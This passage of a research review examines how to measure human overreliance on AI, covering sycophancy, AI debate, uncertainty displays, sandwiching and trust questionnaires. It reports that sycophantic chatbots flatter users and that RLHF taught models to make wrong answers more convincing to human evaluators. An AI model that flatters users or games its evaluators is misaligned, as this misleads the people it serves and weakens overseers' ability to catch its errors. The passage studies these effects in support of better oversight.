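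Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favor, the gap between people with opposite leanings should widen.

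Chatting with the AI narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although the AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but still did not detectably widen it compared with no chat (p = .34). On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of its influence was useful.

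Both teams found that more sycophancy leaves people closer to their original view. Their findings on what users like seem to conflict, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a moderately sycophantic AI with a very sycophantic one, and their participants rated the very sycophantic one as less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer approval to criticism but not want ever more approval.

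### Wrong answers that people accept

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people rate wrong answers highly because they sound convincing, the language model may learn to make its mistakes more convincing.

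*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect, using two small models that are now long out of date. Thirty-five evaluators saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. For the passage task, the team ran RLHF twice, once with general preferences from a public chatbot-rating site and once with judgments of answers to this kind of question.

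| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. An error rate of 58.5% with two options is worse than chance. Evaluators who checked programs made more errors after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the errors.

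The last column shows overreliance in the traditional sense, so it includes mistakes that evaluators would have made unaided. Those mistakes cannot easily explain the increase, because Wen and colleagues calculated both rates on questions that the model got wrong before and after RLHF. The increase is also weak evidence about trust in a particular system, because the evaluators could not tell the two versions apart. They accepted more errors because the arguments and programs had become harder to fault.

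*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined whether AI assistance helps people with hard questions, using 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's output directly, a form of help called Top-2, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right (p = .006). Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = .213).

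The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. However, the 5.3 points were a gain, so there is no evidence that the AI's help caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided. People adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not, but many might have chosen those answers anyway. The result is better evidence that people could not recognize the AI's errors than that its help caused their mistakes.

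### Debates with human judges

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope people can use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge always agrees with one debater and disagrees with the other, so an agreement rate with "the AI" is meaningless, and asking whether the judge trusts "the AI" would be ambiguous. The verdict is also meant to be used as training feedback, so its accuracy is the natural outcome to measure.

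Confidence matters because a developer could give less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure of. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

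Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an early study, made the AI systems more persuasive. Judges became more accurate when the systems were debaters but less accurate when the systems were consultants. An AI's persuasiveness is therefore a poor measure of whether it informs people.

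Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies (sessions with a single consultant), participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, so participants in the consultancies would have scored better by always saying 50%.

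The consultancy sessions also provide a measure of appropriate reliance. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 74.7% of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.65, so judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They still lost accuracy overall, correcting about 62 mistakes but abandoning about 71 right answers, because the consultant happened to be wrong in 140 of these 223 sessions.

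In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person judged only one debate or consultancy about a little-known scientific or technical development. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Roughly half of the judges in each group held a false general belief about the topic, which made them likely to start with a wrong answer. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing (p ≈ .18). The difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance (p ≈ .3).

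Across Carro and colleagues' debate conditions, human judges were right more often when they were confident, but they were also overconfident. They were right in 61.3% of all verdicts and in 75.0% of those they gave with at least 85% confidence. Keeping only these confident verdicts would make the feedback more accurate, but would leave just 27.6% of the verdicts.

Debate can reduce overreliance because people ignore it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with different kinds of AI assistance. When they saw the AI's reasoning and judgment, they reached 86% accuracy on examples the AI had judged correctly, but showing its full output also led to overreliance. Debate did not lead to overreliance, but raters who saw debates did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Measuring only overreliance would have made debate look better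 than the other assistance, although it may have had no effect on the raters.

### Expressed uncertainty, explanations and sources

Researchers can check whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out that this check alone cannot establish the risk of overreliance, which also depends on how people respond.

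Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. A control group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before they answered.

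Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer searches and followed fewer links, so someone could wrongly infer from their confidence ratings alone that they had been more careful. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

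The finding about individual words is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment that *PaperTrail* (2026) describes. In that experiment, similar cues reduced overreliance but often slowed people down. The cues did not reliably improve appropriate reliance there either. Separate agreement rates for Villavicencio and colleagues' four correct answers and four wrong ones would help settle this.

Explanations and sources affect reliance differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, though inconsistencies within an explanation reduced overreliance. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support, so a higher trust score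 may not mean that the citations were useful.

These experiments give people a fixed answer to accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that much everyday use of language models is different. People revise their requests over many turns, so there may be no single moment when they decide. They may also accept one paragraph of an answer and reject the next, and often there is no correct answer.

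In the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, how the model's influence develops over a conversation, and whether users open its sources. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if she uses the model and does not achieve what she wanted.

Measuring how much text people keep would show reliance in tasks where an agreement rate can't, but it wouldn't show whether the text was worth keeping. Judging by outcomes can mislead, as Fok and Weld pointed out, because good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. It can also miss harm, since someone who wants to feel justified after an argument gets what she wanted if a sycophantic chatbot makes her feel that way. Ibrahim and colleagues would also track well-being, which might reveal the harm later if her relationship with the person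 she argued with suffers.

### Where a trust score would have misled

Three further comparisons tested whether trust and influence change together. In the *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical AI-written opinions about imagined conflicts and told them the opinions came from either a person or an AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of the banner added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

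In the donation experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity. The table lists these three with the experiments in which ratings and other outcomes diverged most clearly.

| Comparison | Trust or approval | Other outcome | Likely conclusion from trust or approval alone |
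|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic or disapproving chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Trust higher for the sycophantic one | Less willingness to repair the conflict | The sycophantic chatbot gives better advice |
| After or before RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | Approval 6 to 14 points higher after | Accuracy barely higher; more errors accepted | Training made the model better at the task |
| "AI" or "human" label (Cheng and colleagues) | Moral trust 1.09 points lower for "AI" | No detectable difference in influence | Disclosing that advice comes from an AI protects people |
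| Warning or no warning (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Moral trust 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations lower | No detectable difference in influence | The warning protects people |
| Chatbot or human advisor (Maier and colleagues) | Trust 0.92 standard deviations higher for the chatbot | No detectable difference in donations | The chatbot has more influence on donations |

The evidence on warnings is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The longer warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, but the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 0.20, so an effect large enough to matter remains possible. It also reduced performance trust by a similar amount, 0.11. The result for willingness to repair the relationship is firmer, because the interval for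 the longer warning rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, greater trust did not lead to different donations, but this does not show that trust has no effect on whether people follow advice. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. When advisors suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90. Because these suggestions were so similar, average donations would have been similar even if people had followed the chatbot more closely.

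Some attitudes may still be related to influence. In the experiment with "AI" and "human" labels, sycophantic opinions had more effect on people who considered their source objective. These people may have been persuaded because the source seemed objective, or they may have called it objective because it had persuaded them. Both warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment made the chatbot seem less objective, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. Even if seeming objective does increase influence, a change that small might have had no detectable effect.

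## Which measure supports which claim

Trust scores, agreement rates and rates of accepted errors support different conclusions, so researchers have to choose a main outcome before they begin. For studies of overreliance, the argument for choosing behavior is:

1. Overreliance does harm through the decisions people make.
2. Trust scores predict those decisions only weakly.
3. Decisions in experiments resemble decisions in ordinary use.
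4. Studies of overreliance should therefore take behavior as their main outcome.

The behavior in question is how people treat right and wrong advice, since an agreement rate alone says nothing about errors.

### Does the harm come through decisions?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* defines overreliance as a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the system. In one of its examples, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer who admired the model would have done no harm if they had looked up the citations, and a lawyer in a hurry could still have filed the same brief despite distrusting the model.

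But attitudes can also do harm over months, without any single bad decision. A hospital director who is impressed by an X-ray classifier may buy it for six more wards, not replace radiologists who retire, and oppose a rule requiring a second person to read every image. An experiment with 100 X-rays would not measure any of these effects. The same paper distinguishes overreliance on particular outputs from "overdependence", a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgment, which can erode skills or lead people to depend on a chatbot emotionally.

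Buying, delegating and opposing a rule are also behavior, and hospital records would measure them better than the director's trust score. But such records take months to collect, and a questionnaire may be the only early warning. When the harm is a state of mind, such as loneliness, researchers have to ask people about it. So the claim that harm comes through decisions is true when people accept wrong advice, but not for every harm that AI use can cause.

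### The case for questionnaires

Trust scores correlate only weakly with reliance, but short and noisy tasks may hide a stronger relationship. Even if the correlation were perfect, trust scores would not measure overreliance, because they contain no information about which advice was wrong.

Verí (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Beyond AI Literacy*: trust scales predict whether people say they would rely on a system but do not measure competence. Asking people to rate their own competence may not measure it either. Verí pooled three studies that compared self-rated knowledge of AI with test results and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might match test results more closely.

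Kohn and colleagues give the best argument for asking people anyway. People who trust a system and people who distrust it can act the same way. The night doctor accepts the classifier's answers despite distrusting it, while a colleague may accept them because she trusts it. Kohn and colleagues say many researchers use a single measure, often a behavioral one, and claim without further evidence that it captures trust. They recommend adding a validated questionnaire, which can help separate the effects of trust and workload. If the questionnaire and the behavior disagree, they allow that each may capture a different part of the process by which a person's view of a system leads them to take a risk on it, so they don't conclude that one measure is faulty.

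A questionnaire can help explain why people accept an AI's errors, which is a good reason to include one in nearly every study. A hospital that wants doctors to accept fewer of a classifier's errors needs to know whether to correct their opinion of the classifier or hire another doctor to reduce their workload. Whatever the cause, only the record of accepted errors shows how large the problem is. A trust score alone cannot identify workload as the cause, so the questionnaire should also include questions about workload and self-confidence.

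### Where intention ends and behavior begins

Some studies try to cover behavior by adding one more question. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student who gets a course schedule from a human advisor. In half of the versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then found the mistake using a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic alert from the AI. The final schedule was always correct.

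Participants rated their trust in the advisor and, if there was an AI, in the AI and in the two as a team. They also rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the advisor again. The overlooked course lowered trust in the advisor, but trust in the AI did not detectably rise when it caught the mistake. Average ratings for using the advisor again were:

| How the mistake came to light | No mistake | Mistake |
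|---|---|---|
| The advisor checked the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| The advisor asked the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| The AI raised an alert | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The drop looks smallest with automatic alerts, though the differences between the three drops could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues' study measured two attitudes, or an attitude and an intention, but not reliance. They treat the reuse rating as a "behavioral proxy" and conclude that trust and reliance show similar patterns, but participants gave that rating in the same questionnaire as their trust ratings. The advisor's mistake accounted for 15% of the variation in the reuse rating and 12% of the variation in a general trust rating, as one would expect if both questions reflected the same attitude. Participants were told to follow the guidance and could not check it, so they never decided whether to rely on an advisor.

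A study measures behavior rather than intention when participants commit to a choice that has consequences for them. Kim and colleagues could have asked participants for a second schedule, paid a bonus if it was valid, and let them choose between the same advisor, a different one and the rule book. That choice would count as behavior even in a simulation, as it did when Dietvorst and colleagues let people tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts. But it would show only whether people return to an advisor. To study overreliance, the researchers would have to make some of the advice wrong and leave it uncorrected until participants had decided.

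### Laboratory decisions and real ones

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people make decisions in experiments as they do elsewhere. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most studies recorded one-off interactions, although people may change how they use a system as they get to know it.

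Experts can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These percentages do not apply directly to clinics, because the system was simulated and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time.

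Laboratory studies could overstate or understate overreliance. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high, so studies with low stakes could overstate it. But studies could also understate it if they leave out the interruptions and time pressure of a real ward.

Low stakes limit the conclusions an experiment can support. Such an experiment can show that people accept more of an AI's errors with one interface than with another, provided that higher stakes would not affect the two interfaces differently, but it cannot show how many errors a particular hospital's doctors accept. Low stakes are no reason to prefer questionnaires, since participants also have nothing to lose when they answer the experiment's trust questions.

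To find that out, the hospital would have to test them at work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that check whether people recognize mistakes in AI-generated advice, and discusses using them with healthcare staff. During a drill on a live ward, someone would have to withdraw each false classification before it affected a patient.

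### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can count accepted errors only if they know which advice was wrong. This is difficult when an AI is more capable than the people who oversee it, because its errors are rarer and harder to recognize. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more. Suppose an AI and the key to a set of yes-or-no questions are each wrong 5% of the time, independently. The AI then contradicts the key in 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases, and it is right in half of them. Someone who accepted the AI's answer when it was right and the key was wrong would appear to be overrelying.

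One solution is to plant errors in output that is otherwise known to be good. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing projects, three with errors and two without. Accepting a faulty draft counted as overreliance, and rejecting a good one as underreliance. Both counts are necessary because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of how well people work with AI. The weakness of the method is that researchers can only plant errors they can think of, and a model trained on human approval may make much more convincing ones.

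Researchers can also use questions whose answers become known later, such as which patients will return to the hospital within a month. Scorers don't need to be smarter than the AI to grade these, but single outcomes depend partly on luck. Some decisions also prevent the answer from ever being known. If a bank follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

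Researchers can also recruit participants who know less than the experimenter. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) calls this "sandwiching". Non-experts who could not do the task reliably alone work with a more capable model, and experts score the result. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, the expert only judges how closely the output matches what the non-expert wanted. The non-experts stand in for future overseers of an AI that knows more than any human.

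*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of gap in knowledge. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (a constructed language). They answered each question, discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's own answers, recorded beforehand, were right for three of the four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, compared with 75% for the model (p = .007), so they would have done slightly better by always adopting its answer.

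Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not detectably improve their accuracy overall, but when the model was wrong, they were right more often than the other half (p < .001). The second comparison was exploratory, but overall accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model had beaten both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the success on these questions may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can. A sandwiching study should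 therefore check that participants' first answers are close to chance.

In a much larger study, overall accuracy barely changed while people corrected far fewer errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI agents. They chose tasks with reliable reference answers and took the most common answer of three raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short justification. Accuracy went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But where the model's own answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and where it was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The model was right 65.3% of the time, so the two changes almost cancel:

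0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

Shi and colleagues treat this comparison as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still have missed that the raters now shared more of the model's mistakes.

These methods can only show how people respond to errors that someone can identify. Applying the results to a far more capable AI assumes that people would respond similarly to errors that nobody will ever be able to identify.

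### Matching measures to claims

Studies of overreliance should use behavior as their main outcome, but many claims about AI systems don't concern overreliance. The table gives a minimum design for each of five common claims.

| Claim | Main measure | Minimum design |
|---|---|---|
| People like it | Ratings of trust and satisfaction | Random assignment to versions; a validated questionnaire after real use |
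| People will adopt it | Continued use | A free choice between the system and a realistic alternative, followed for weeks |
| People are influenced by it | Difference in final decisions | Random assignment to different advice, or to advice and no advice |
| People defer too much | Right answers abandoned for wrong advice, and the accuracy lost by switching too often | Known answers; first answers recorded; right and wrong advice; a reward for accuracy |
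| People can tell when it errs | Gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice, or d′ | The same, with many cases of each kind and realistic errors |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's suggestion adopted it 61% of the time when it was wrong and only 77% of the time when it was right. The first figure alone looks like excessive deference, but the 16-point gap suggests that people had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

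### A study plan

Suppose several hospitals want to know whether junior doctors defer too much to the X-ray classifier, and whether doctors who trust it more also defer more. A research team collects 1,000 old X-rays for which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, runs the classifier on them and records its mistakes, so the study can use real errors instead of invented ones. Each doctor then reads 200 of the X-rays, 100 on each of two days, and the classifier is correct on 80% of them. Every doctor gets a different selection so that the result does not depend on a few unusual X-rays.

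Doctors in the main group give an answer, see the classifier's answer, and then answer again. Asking for a first answer can change how people treat advice, so a smaller group sees the advice immediately. A third group answers twice without advice, to show how often doctors change their answers on their own. The team pays a bonus based on randomly drawn first and final answers, so doctors have a reason to take both seriously.

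The number of X-rays matters because few of them are informative about overreliance. If the doctors resemble User X, who was right and the classifier wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays, each doctor provides about 20 such cases. Suppose that doctors abandon their right answer in half of these cases on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then:

reliability = 0.15² / (0.15² + (0.25 − 0.15²) / 20) ≈ 0.66

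With only one day's 10 cases, it would be about 0.50.

The number of doctors depends on how weak a correlation the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation of r at the usual significance level:

number of people ≈ (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

This gives about 123 people for r = 0.25 and 346 for r = 0.15. Noise in the measures raises these numbers by weakening the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.25 and the reliability is 0.9 for trust scores and 0.50 for the overreliance rate, the team should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.17, and detecting it takes about 277 people. A sample of 350 is enough even if some doctors miss the second day.

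The questionnaire comes last on each day, so it cannot affect that day's decisions. It includes the trust and distrust statements of the Jian scale, which the team averages separately, and questions about workload and self-confidence. The team compares the first day's trust scores with the second day's decisions, so that doctors cannot adjust their ratings to fit those decisions. The first day's questions might still influence the second day's decisions, so the team takes its main estimate of overreliance from the first day.

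Finally, the team publishes the number of cases for all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, classifier answers and final answers, separately for each group and day. Suppose that doctors start with 70 right answers per 100 X-rays. They abandon 5 of the 10 right answers that the classifier disagrees with, accept 10 of the 20 corrections it offers, and finish with 75 right. A warning label that cut both rates from 50% to 30% would reduce overreliance, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. But the doctors would lose 3 right answers and gain 6, finishing with 73 instead of 75.
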